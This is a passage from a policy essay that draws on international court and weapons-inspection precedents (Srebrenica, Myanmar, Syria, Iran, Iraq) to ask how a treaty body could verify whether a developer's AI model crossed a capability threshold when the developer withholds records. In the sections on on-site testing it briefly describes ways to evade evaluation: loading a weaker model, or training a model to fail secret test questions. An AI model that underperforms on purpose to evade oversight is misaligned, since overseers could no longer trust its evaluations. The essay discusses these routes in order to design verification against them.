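The Court also held that charges of exceptional gravity require evidence that is "fully conclusive". It found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, but that Bosnia had not proved Serbia was responsible for their acts. It did find that Serbia had failed in its duties to prevent the genocide and punish those responsible.

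The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented. He thought it was reasonable to expect the unredacted minutes to clarify genocidal intent and Serbia's responsibility, the questions on which Bosnia lost. He argued that if the Court would not order Serbia to produce them, it should have shifted the burden of proof or allowed inferences as freely as in *Corfu Channel*. Ahmed Mahiou, the judge Bosnia had appointed for the case, also criticised the failure to obtain the documents. Because the Court never requested them, it had no refusal to note under Article 49, and Bosnia got neither the documents nor an inference from their absence.

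The outcome can reasonably be defended, because the redacted passages could have concealed many things short of genocide that Serbia would also have had reason to hide, such as payments to Bosnian Serb officers. The criminal tribunal later made many of the minutes public in the trial of Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of the Yugoslav general staff. They document extensive support for the Bosnian Serb army, but the Court had already found such support from other evidence.

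This does little to justify the procedure, because most of the judges could not have known in 2007 what the redacted passages contained. An international body that thinks it has enough evidence about Firm A should still request the test logs, or send an independent expert to read them, before deciding they don't matter.

### Myanmar's refusal to cooperate

On 19 November 2026 the Court decided another genocide case in which the accused state, Myanmar, had kept investigators out. In 2017 Myanmar's army carried out what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Myanmar described the operations as counter-terrorism.

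When The Gambia brought its case against Myanmar, it asked the International Court of Justice (2020) to order Myanmar to admit UN fact-finders. The Court did not, but it ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence and report regularly on its compliance. The Standard's *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence* (2026) describes a January hearing at which The Gambia's lawyers accused Myanmar's army of deliberately destroying evidence.

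Before the judgment, a Just Security commentary argued that Myanmar would probably lose if it produced no evidence and made no persuasive argument, because The Gambia would then appear to have met its burden of proof. This is the reasoning behind a prima facie case. *Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) finds the same standard in the Court's case law.

Genocide claims require stronger proof. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) warned that the "fully conclusive" standard made findings of genocide rare by design. To infer genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct, a court must also find that it could reasonably draw no other inference. The Gambia could not rely on earlier convictions by an international criminal tribunal, whereas Bosnia had done so for Srebrenica.

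The Gambia still won, with the judges finding by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). AFP's *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court* (2026) calls this the first such finding against a state in the Court's 80-year history.

In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice discussed Myanmar's non-cooperation in four paragraphs of the part on how much weight to give the evidence. The court separately listed the factors relevant to genocidal intent, including the selective targeting of Rohingya villages, sexual violence, attacks on children, and the systematic nature and scale of the operations. Non-cooperation is not among the headings for those factors.

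Investigators had collected much of the evidence elsewhere. The UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) supplied 40 detailed witness statements and nine analytical reports. According to IIMM's *ICJ* page, the judges gave considerable weight to the statements and six of the reports because of IIMM's demanding methods. The Court also found that Myanmar had violated the 2020 order to preserve evidence. A state can therefore break a duty to keep records even if nobody can establish what the lost records contained. The AI treaty could impose the same duty on State A as soon as the body opens an inquiry, so that Firm A could not lawfully delete the logs during the dispute.

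The dissent shows how much judges can disagree when applying the "only reasonable inference" test. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* reports that the six judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but considered forced displacement and collective punishment reasonable explanations too. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, notes that the judges agreed that genocidal intent need not be the only intent. An army may want both to drive people out and to destroy them as a group, so a court has to test whether another explanation excludes genocide.

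The same test would be useful for Firm A. The firm may have both valuable trade secrets and a model over the threshold, so proof that the secrets are real would explain the refusal but would not show that the model is safe. The refusal alone could never satisfy the test, because a firm under the threshold might also refuse in order to protect its secrets.

The earlier numbers for Firm A show how demanding such a standard would be. Judges do not express reasonable doubt as a percentage, but suppose the body required 99 per cent certainty, or odds of 99. The independent evidence gave odds of 1.25, so the refusal would need a likelihood ratio of 99/1.25, or about 79. If 90 per cent of firms over the threshold refuse, no more than about 1.1 per cent of innocent firms could refuse. Even good arrangements for protected access are unlikely to keep refusals by innocent firms that low.

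A finding that a model has crossed a threshold need not require so much certainty, because it would be a judgment about the model's abilities, and State A might have done nothing wrong. In the Bosnian case, for the lesser charges of failing to prevent and punish genocide, the Court required a high level of certainty appropriate to their seriousness. But the more a treaty treats crossing the threshold as misconduct by State A, the stronger the argument for the stricter standard.

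### What "unable to verify" means

Weapons inspectors can report that a state has withheld evidence without deciding what that evidence would show. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Under its standard agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons, its 35-state Board of Governors can report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the Agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion".

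A finding that the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material describes what the inspectors know. It does not mean that the state has diverted any. Fisher and Mayhew's *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements* gives the example of nuclear plants in a war zone, where the Agency might be unable to verify anything because inspectors could not safely enter.

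A state that bars inspectors from a site it must open has broken its agreement even if the site is empty, though this breach may be less serious than a secret weapons programme. The IAEA's term "non-compliance" can cover either kind of breach, and the agency's Statute does not define it. Fisher and Mayhew report that the negotiators of the standard agreement removed an explicit reference to compliance from the draft, and argue that the vagueness may be deliberate because the cases differ so much.

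By their count, the Agency had reported six states to the Security Council for non-compliance by 2022. Romania was the mildest case. After the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu, its new government asked for a special inspection because it suspected that the old one had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium. North Korea's case is closer to Firm A's. Inspections in 1992 revealed discrepancies in its declarations, so the Agency was already suspicious when North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993.

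Treaties also differ in who makes the final judgment. Chalmers and Wingo (2024) explain in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that the test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force, would leave this judgment to its member states, based on raw and analysed data from its monitoring organisation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors must report any "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties", but a council of states decides whether there was a violation. The AI treaty could divide these roles in the same way. Its inspectors would report that they could not verify that Firm A's model was below the threshold, and the body's members would decide whether to make a threshold finding.

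### Syria's destroyed building

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in the Syrian desert. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new structure. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008, then refused to let them return. Syria said the building had been a military site with no nuclear purpose. It also denied inspectors access to three other sites that, according to information given to the IAEA, were connected with Dair Alzour.

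Despite the clearance, the inspectors' samples from Dair Alzour contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli bombs, but the Agency thought this unlikely. Satellite images showed a building about the right size and shape for a reactor, with a suitable supply of cooling water, and the Agency had information about Syria's purchases. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in non-compliance the next month, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

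The Agency reached no such conclusion about the three other places. Syria had refused access to them too, but the Agency had much less evidence and said it could not assess what they were. In September 2025 the Agency reported that samples from one of the three also contained processed uranium, so its caution in 2011 had left a real lead unresolved for 14 years.

An AI body that followed this approach would need evidence about each model separately. If Firm A refused to open its records on three models and investigators had good evidence about only one, they could make a threshold finding only for that one.

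### Iran in 2025

The dispute with Iran shows how easily governments can treat a finding about cooperation as a broader finding. From 2019, IAEA inspectors found traces of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites, and they judged Iran's explanations not credible. A May 2025 IAEA report linked several of these places to an undeclared nuclear programme that Iran had run until the early 2000s.

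On 12 June 2025 the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities constituted non-compliance. It also expressed concern that the IAEA could not provide assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said a few days later that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

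Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, the day after the vote, saying that Iran was close to having nuclear weapons. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel had prepared its attack long before the Board met, so the vote can hardly have caused it. But Iran accused the Agency of providing a pretext for the attack and suspended cooperation, and the remaining inspectors left in early July. The Agency could no longer confirm the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Britain, France and Germany had the earlier UN sanctions restored in September, and in November the Board again demanded that Iran account for the uranium.

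The inspectors knew less about Iran's uranium at the end of 2025 than they had before the June vote. An AI body could lose access in the same way if State A expelled the body's staff in response to a threshold finding. The body should therefore secure copies of the logs and chip records it is entitled to before it announces a decision.

### Challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty

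The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strictest rules on access. Any member state can demand a short-notice search of any place in another member's territory. This is called a challenge inspection, and the other state has no right to refuse it. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

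The inspected state has a right and a duty to make every reasonable effort to show that it has complied. It may use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but if it gives the inspectors less than full access, it must try to settle the concern another way. If Firm A's treaty had the same rule, a reply of "trade secret" would be incomplete unless the firm also proposed another way to check the model.

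The convention contains no instruction to infer guilt from obstruction. Inspectors must report their factual findings and their assessment of how much access and cooperation they received. The Executive Council then considers whether there was a violation. A state that kept inspectors out of a laboratory could be criticized, and perhaps penalized, without a finding that it had hidden nerve gas inside.

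Nobody knows how the council would treat such a report, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, observes that states do not use such rights when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. The paper proposes that unusual computing activity trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

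### Iraq

Iraq in 2002 and 2003 is the main warning against reading too much into incomplete disclosure. Iraq had made and used chemical weapons in the 1980s and lied to UN inspectors for much of the 1990s. In November 2002 the Security Council gave it a final opportunity to disclose its weapons programmes. Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages in December, many of them recycled from earlier declarations, and still could not account for large quantities of chemical agents and anthrax. It said it had secretly destroyed them in 1991 but had few records to prove this.

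Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons in Iraq, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had not genuinely accepted disarmament. But he also said the unanswered questions neither showed that Iraq still had banned weapons nor ruled it out. In February he warned against concluding that weapons existed just because Iraq had not accounted for them. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA reported no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Blix said the remaining disarmament tasks would take months.

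The American and British governments went much further. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council in February that Iraq had, by a conservative estimate, 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent. President George W. Bush argued in the State of the Union address that Iraq had given no evidence of destroying its anthrax and was evidently hiding something. Both governments also relied on intelligence, including an Iraqi informant's false claims about mobile weapons laboratories, but Iraq's evasiveness made weak intelligence easier to believe. The CIA acknowledged in *Misreading Intentions*, a 2006 review, that its analysts had interpreted Iraqi behaviour as deception about existing weapons and had given too little thought to other explanations.

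The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country more freely than UN inspectors had ever been able to. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found only small numbers of old munitions and no new stockpile. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume some weapons work once sanctions ended. Iraq had deceived the inspectors and violated its duty to disclose, but it did not have the stockpiles that governments had inferred.

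Investigators later documented several reasons for Iraq's evasiveness. Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he feared Iran more than the United States and did not want Iran to see how weak Iraq had become. Iraqi officials believed, with some justification, that inspectors passed information to American intelligence, and they worried about Saddam's personal security. They had destroyed weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, to conceal how many they had owned. By 2002 they could no longer prove that they were telling the truth, and nobody had reason to trust them because they had lied before.

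Analysts could also overstate the evidence from the missing records by treating related gaps as independent. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent chance that a state has hidden weapons, or odds of 0.25, and finds five gaps in its accounts. Each gap is twice as probable if the weapons exist as if they do not. If the gaps are independent, the odds rise to 0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, a probability of about 89 per cent. But if a single decision to destroy weapons without keeping records caused all five gaps, they count as one piece of evidence, and the odds rise only to 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, or about 33 per cent.

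Firm A could have the same problem. If an automatic deletion policy erased five sets of test logs, the body should ask when the firm adopted the policy and whether anyone had warned it to keep the files, rather than count five suspicious omissions. Firm A may also fear a rival laboratory more than the international body, because disclosure might reveal how far behind the firm is. Saddam similarly feared Iran more than the United States, and disclosure might have revealed Iraq's weakness.

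### Traces outside the laboratory

Nuclear inspectors can wipe a wall with a cloth and send the cloth to a laboratory, which may find uranium particles years after the material is gone. In Syria, particles remained even after the government had demolished and covered its building. Particles also help inspectors choose between explanations, since there are few innocent reasons for processed uranium to be in warehouse dust.

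Chips, buildings and electricity bills show only the scale of AI training, and two training runs of the same size can produce models of very different ability. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how the inspector's question changes from whether a substance is present to whether a capability is dangerous. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

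Iraq's evasiveness was hard to interpret even though inspectors could visit factories and test samples. An AI oversight body that had only chip counts would have less direct evidence about the disputed fact, so it would be tempted to rely more on a developer's refusal to disclose evidence. It would need to be especially cautious, because refusals would be no more useful for telling guilty firms from innocent ones.

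If Firm A gave inspectors access, they might be better off than Blix's team, because they could run new tests on the model itself, whereas nobody could repeat the destruction of Iraq's weapons. They would need skilled staff to run those tests. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A poorly staffed team might fail to elicit the model's full abilities and wrongly report that it was below the threshold.

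The body would also have much less time. The IAEA took almost four years to reach its conclusion about Syria's building, and the dispute over Iran's undeclared sites had lasted about six years when the Board voted. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. If an inquiry into Firm A took as long as the Syrian one, the firm could have replaced the model twice before the body reached a finding.

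In all the nuclear and chemical weapons disputes described here, as in the WTO cases, the government itself controlled the suspected sites or the missing records. If Firm A holds the logs instead, and State A's officials search its offices without finding them, the inspectors can fairly report that they could not verify the model's capability. If State A could seize the logs but does nothing, the international body can hold it responsible for that failure without claiming to know what the logs contain.

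## When confidentiality excuses a refusal

Firm A says it cannot hand over its records because they are trade secrets. Arbitrators, WTO panels and weapons inspectors have all faced this claim and have mostly judged it case by case. A treaty could instead define in advance what counts as a satisfactory explanation for withholding records.

### A test with four conditions

The international body could accept confidentiality as an excuse if four conditions hold: (1) the information is secret, and valuable because it is secret; (2) disclosing it to this recipient would cause real harm; (3) the body did not offer protected access good enough to prevent that harm; and (4) the developer proposed another workable way to answer the body's question. This combination is a proposal, but parts of it have precedents. The IBA Rules exclude confidential evidence only on compelling grounds, and under the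 Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that limits access is expected to settle the concern another way.

Secrecy is the easiest condition to check. Firm A cannot meet it for a score it has already published, or for a training method that a rival has described in a paper. Harm depends on who receives the information. The body does not train models, so Firm A would have to explain how a training method might get from the body to a competitor. The cost of a halt should not count as harm here, because if it did, firms over the threshold would always have the best excuse for refusing.

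Whether the protected access was adequate depends on details such as who the inspectors are. Requiring the firm to propose a substitute for the withheld evidence is probably the most useful condition for telling innocent firms from the others, because a firm under the threshold benefits from finding another way to prove it. Sometimes no substitute exists, and then the body should not blame the firm for failing to propose one.

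Firm A knows its own secrets, so it should have to explain what they are worth and what harm it fears. The body should have to show what access it offered. The International Bar Association (2021), in its commentary on the Rules, suggests that parties relying on confidentiality or privilege might list what they withhold. Firm A's list could give the date, author and type of each file without revealing its contents. The list would also confirm that the March tests took place.

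If the body accepts the excuse, it draws no inference, but it still does not know whether the model is over the threshold. If it rejects the excuse, the other conditions for an inference, such as independent evidence, still apply.

### Why privilege is different

Privilege is a right to withhold certain communications regardless of what they would prove. The best-known kind protects what clients and their lawyers tell each other. The IBA Rules let a tribunal exclude privileged evidence, and suggest that it consider the need to protect legal advice and settlement talks, what the parties expected at the time, and whether a party has waived the privilege. They also mention fairness between parties whose legal systems differ, for example on whether they protect advice from a company's in-house lawyers.

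Courts usually refuse to infer anything from a valid claim of legal privilege, because clients who expected the claim to count against them would tell their lawyers less. The House of Lords took this view in *Wentworth v Lloyd* in 1864. For almost two decades, the US appeals court for patent cases did the opposite, allowing an inference that a lawyer's opinion was unfavourable if an accused infringer withheld it. The court abandoned that rule in *Knorr-Bremse v Dana* in 2004 because the inference was distorting relations between lawyers and clients.

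Other privileges, such as the one against self-incrimination, give weaker protection. American prosecutors may not ask a jury to infer guilt from a defendant's silence, but in *Baxter v Palmigiano* (1976) the US Supreme Court accepted that silence can count against a party in a civil case. An AI treaty should therefore specify which privileges rule out an adverse inference.

Trade secrecy has the narrow purpose of keeping rivals from taking a secret, and courts regularly order companies to produce trade secrets under protective conditions. That purpose doesn't require shielding a firm from an adverse inference when it refuses to disclose. The body seeking the evidence can reduce the harm from disclosure by offering protected access, and it can ask the firm for its reasons if the firm still refuses.

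A memo from Firm A's lawyers on whether the March results legally count as a crossing would be privileged. The results would not be, even if an employee emailed them to the lawyers. The treaty should include this rule, because otherwise a developer could claim privilege over every dangerous-capability test by running it through its legal department.

### How AI firms resist disclosure

Lawsuits about software give some idea of the explanations to expect from developers. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng examine mostly American cases and find that companies either deny that the other side needs the evidence or object to the cost and risk of producing it.

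Two courts disagreed about whether defendants in criminal cases should get the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California court refused access, partly because published descriptions and validation studies seemed sufficient. In *Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court granted it, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies. The defence could also cite FST, a similar program. An audit of FST's code had revealed an undisclosed choice that could overstate the likelihood of guilt, and nobody could have found that choice from a description of the method.

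Firm A could likewise offer the body a summary of its tests. Under the four conditions, the summary would be a workable substitute for the withheld evidence only if an outsider could check it. The firm might also say that the model is irrelevant because it is a research prototype, much as the insurer UnitedHealth described its care-prediction model as only a guide for doctors.

Companies' more familiar objections to producing evidence concern competition, privacy and burden. For competitive reasons, Meta withheld the mix of data used to train its Llama 2 model. When news publishers asked OpenAI for users' conversations, its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited privacy and called for something like an "AI privilege". That privilege would protect what users tell a model, so it would not help Firm A withhold its own tests. Companies also object that requests are too burdensome. Cen and colleagues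 describe a trap in which a claimant cannot justify a request without evidence that only the company has. The body would face the same trap if it had to name the exact log it wanted before Firm A would say which logs exist.

One form of access can often replace another. Good documentation and enough computing power may partly make up for limited access to a model. If documentation is too sensitive, access to the model and its logs may support many of the same conclusions. A company can therefore protect what it considers most sensitive while the claimant still gets an answer.

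Under a proposed three-part test, a court would first compare the evidence each side has. It would reject the request if the claimant could already prove its case, or could not prove it even with everything the company has. Next, the court would divide the benefit of the requested access by its risk. The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access on its own, and the risk is the company's expected loss. Finally, the court would check that this ratio is at least as high as the ratio for the minimum access needed to establish the claim.

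Suppose the body asks for a copy of Firm A's model, and building an equivalent would cost the body $3 billion. If the copy has a 5 per cent chance of leaking and a leak would cost the firm $20 billion, the firm's expected loss is $1 billion, and the ratio of the body's cost to that loss is 3. The minimum access might be supervised tests on the firm's own computers. The body would still need a $3 billion model to run these tests without the firm's help. But if the chance of a leak is only 0.5 per cent, the expected loss falls to $100 million and the ratio rises to 30, so the body should ask for the tests. These figures are invented, and a court would struggle to estimate real ones. The formula also counts only the firm's losses, although a stolen frontier model could harm many other people.

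Finally, the company may propose an alternative that is just as useful for proving the claim and has no worse a ratio. Cen and colleagues would even let it accept an adverse inference instead of giving access. This makes sense in a private lawsuit, where a company that keeps its secret loses the disputed point. It suits a treaty less well, because an innocent firm with very valuable secrets might accept the inference and lead the body to a false conclusion. A firm over the threshold might also accept the inference and continue training, if the inference was too weak to bring a halt on its own.

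### What the body needs to see

The files that would hurt Firm A most if they leaked are not always the ones that matter most to a threshold finding.

| Record | Harm from a leak | Relevance to a capability threshold | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very high, since a thief could run the model | High, but only when someone tests the model | Tests on the firm's computers |
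| Training methods | High, since rivals could copy them | Low | A description of the tools used in tests |
| Training data | High | Indirect | Main topics and their proportions |
| Computation records | Moderate | Indirect, though decisive for a computation limit | The total for the training run |
| Evaluation scores | Low | High, if the tests were good | A yes-or-no statement about the threshold |
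| Raw test logs | Moderate to high | High, since they show whether the tests were good | A random or redacted sample |

*A proposed ranking. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training.*

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) rank disclosures about a firm's internal evaluations by how much they reveal. A simple assertion reveals the least. For example, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. A firm reveals more by describing its methods and sample sizes, and the most by handing over full reports and transcripts. Transcripts may contain details about specific pathogens or weaknesses in the model's safeguards, so a firm can have good reasons to redact them. But they can also show whether a low score reflects a real limit on the model's abilities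 or a poor test.

The body could test the model without seeing any of these files. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, but cannot examine its internal workings. They can still ask for a version without safety training, which will not refuse dangerous tasks. If this version does most of a laboratory's research in a fair test, the body can answer its question without the weights or the training data.

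A low score is harder to interpret. Charnock and colleagues warn that black-box results depend on how skilfully evaluators draw out a model's abilities. Evaluators can also miss an ability by chance. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 1 per cent of the time, evaluators who make 100 attempts have only a 63 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, and they need about 300 attempts to reach 95 per cent. Grey-box access, which includes the probabilities the model assigns to possible words and the ability to train it further, gives better estimates. But those probabilities can also reveal the model's size and design.

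An innocent firm may have to reveal more to clear itself than the body needs to prove that a threshold was crossed. If Firm A allows black-box tests, gets a low score and then refuses deeper access, its refusal is easier to excuse than a refusal of all tests.

Computation records need less protection than they may seem to. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) suggests that developers could file confidential lists of their hardware with an international authority, as states do for nuclear material. Krawec rates the idea as hard to implement while no such authority exists.

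### Letting people read the records

The body could use counsel-only review, in which a few named lawyers read Firm A's files on condition that they do not share them with anyone, including the officials they represent. Arbitrators use the same arrangement between competitors. The lawyers see everything, so the protection depends on their discretion. They may also misread the files. A lawyer who sees an odd result in a test log would normally ask the client's engineers about it, but here that would break the rules. The body would need to clear some independent engineers as well, and each extra reader increases the risk of disclosure.

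The body and Firm A could agree on a question for a neutral expert, such as whether the model scored above 80 on any run in March. The expert would read the logs and reply only "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", so the members of the body would have nothing else to leak. The International Bar Association prefers an outside expert for judging claims of confidentiality because arbitrators who read a document cannot forget it if they later decide to exclude it.

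But nobody can easily check the expert's reading, and a badly chosen question will get a useless answer. A series of answers can also reveal too much, since seven yes-or-no questions can distinguish 128 possibilities, enough to identify a whole-number score between 0 and 100. The treaty should therefore limit the number of questions as well as the detail in each answer.

Firm A could keep the files in a reading room at its offices. Inspectors would enter with an escort, leave their phones outside and use accounts that expire when the visit ends. They could still remember what they read, and Firm A would decide which files to put in the room.

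Cen and colleagues recount that, in the copyright case between news publishers and OpenAI, OpenAI set up two virtual machines where the publishers' lawyers could search its training data. Partway through, all the programs and search results on one machine disappeared. The *New York Times* blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed improper use of the machines. The newspaper said it had spent more than 150 hours on the work. The court later settled on a search for six-word sequences and web addresses from the publishers' articles. This search could miss paraphrased articles. The body should keep its own encrypted copy of its inspectors' work and a log of who changed what.

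Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may have to accept limits on what they see, an arrangement called managed access. The convention's Verification Annex lets the inspected state remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The state can also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals and, where a site has many similar buildings, ask inspectors to choose some at random.

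Random selection would work well for test logs. Suppose Firm A has 100 logs and five of them show a crossing. If inspectors choose 10 at random, they have a 42 per cent chance of opening at least one of the five. With 20 logs the chance is 68 per cent, and with 45 it is 95 per cent, which still leaves more than half of the logs private. If Firm A chose the logs, inspectors might read 95 without finding a crossing. But random selection fails if the firm has left the incriminating logs off the list that inspectors choose from.

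### Running tests on the developer's premises

Inspectors could run their own tests on the computers at Firm A's offices and leave with only the scores, so the weights would stay with the firm. This would answer the body's question more directly than old logs, but the firm could load a weaker model. Inspectors could detect a swap if the treaty required Firm A to register a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, whenever it saved a version of the model. They could then compare the loaded file's hash with the registered one.

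The firm might also see the questions and train its model to fail them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore emphasises keeping the tests secret from the developer. Evaluators may also have too little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rushed test that finds nothing would not clear Firm A.

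### Secure hardware and cryptography

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts data while it is in use, so that even the computer's operator cannot read it. In November 2026, Trask, Messing and colleagues reported in *Double Blind Evals* that they had used one to test Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions Google could not see.

The two sides first agree on the code that the enclave will run. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Each side checks this signed record, called an attestation, against the code it approved. Google then sends the model and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed output and shuts down. In the pilot, staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, judged the model's answers to unpublished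 questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other harms.

Trask and colleagues call this the first such test of one organisation's proprietary, frontier-class model against another's private questions. Testing Firm A's model would still be much harder. The model in this test ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, whereas the largest models need many. AVERI could not inspect all the code, because replacing Google's private components was too much work. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

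In a treaty dispute, it would matter a great deal who operates the enclave. An enclave protects its users as long as the chip manufacturer and the computer's operator do not collude, and Google both operated the computer and owned the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that users must trust the operator to protect the hardware from physical attack. If Firm A ran the enclave in its own building, the body would have to trust the firm it was investigating. A neutral site would be better, though Firm A would then have to send its encrypted weights there. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

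Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. They let someone prove a statement without revealing the information that makes it true. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer publishes a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint of the weights, and the result it claims on a set of test sequences. The proof shows an auditor that the committed weights produce that result. The weights stay secret, but the developer has to declare the model's architecture, which Firm A may also want to hide.

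These proofs are also slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing systems need hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. At 300 seconds each, 2,000 answers would take about a week, and frontier models are far larger. The paper proposes a lighter method that checks a random sample of the calculation. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer, keeping each part under four kilobytes, but it reports timings only for small models, and one component, attention, takes longer to prove as models grow.

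Even a perfect proof would show only that a certain model gave certain answers, not that the questions were good or that the model performed as well as it could.

Other devices would check how much a firm computes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that records the traffic in and out of a group of AI chips. This would be more useful for checking compliance with a computation limit than with a capability threshold. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that states could get around hardware-based checks until research makes substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are closer to being ready for use, though their value depends on whether staff tell the truth.

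In December 2026, the body therefore could not dismiss Firm A's fears by saying that cryptography would protect a frontier model. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. For Firm A, that probably means supervised tests on its premises.

### Evidence that the accusing state cannot see

Suppose State B accuses Firm A of crossing the threshold. The body tests the model in private, finds it below the threshold and closes the case. State B cannot tell whether the inspectors loaded the right model or gave it enough time. Under the IBA Rules, the parties may normally examine whatever a tribunal's expert examined and attend any inspection. The WTO's ban on one-sided communications has a similar purpose.

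The problem is smaller if the secret evidence against Firm A comes from the firm's own records, because the firm knows them and can dispute the body's reading of them. It is worse if State B supplies secret intelligence and the firm never learns what evidence it must answer.

The treaty could allow closed evidence through an explicit provision that specifies who may see what. One model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state that requests a challenge inspection may ask to send an observer. The inspected state should normally accept, and if it refuses, the inspectors record the refusal in their report. State B's observer could watch the body load the model and check its hash without reading the answers.

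British courts use special advocates in some national security cases. These security-cleared lawyers see the secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of someone who may not see it. After seeing it, they generally need permission to discuss the case with that person, so they may miss an innocent explanation. In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that detained terrorism suspects must know enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. The detention could not rest mainly on secret evidence if the suspects had seen only general assertions.

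The rule protects individuals, but the body could adopt something similar. It could publish its test procedure and a summary of the results, and let a cleared advocate for State B examine the rest. A second team could repeat the decisive test. The body should also keep a sealed record for any appeal, so Firm A's secrets would have to stay secure in storage for years.

### The developer's strongest case

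Firm A's best argument is that if a training method reaches a rival, a later ruling in the firm's favour will not make it secret again. The firm may not get compensation either. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex, for example, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is not liable when its staff break confidentiality. Repeated inspections also add to the risk. If each has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious leak, ten independent inspections have an 18 per cent chance of causing at least one.

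The inspectors might also come from rival states. Governments can reject individual nuclear and chemical inspectors, and an AI treaty could let State A do the same after consulting Firm A. But a trusted inspector could later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues mention that evaluators who work with several AI companies could pass on know-how without meaning to.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, objects more generally that checking compliance can expose secrets. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could help distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they could also help spies. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley expects the same conflict over AI. Even a series of computation totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments,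 and future AI systems might extract more from stored data than anyone can today. States that fear this restrict access, which increases doubt and leads other states to demand more access.

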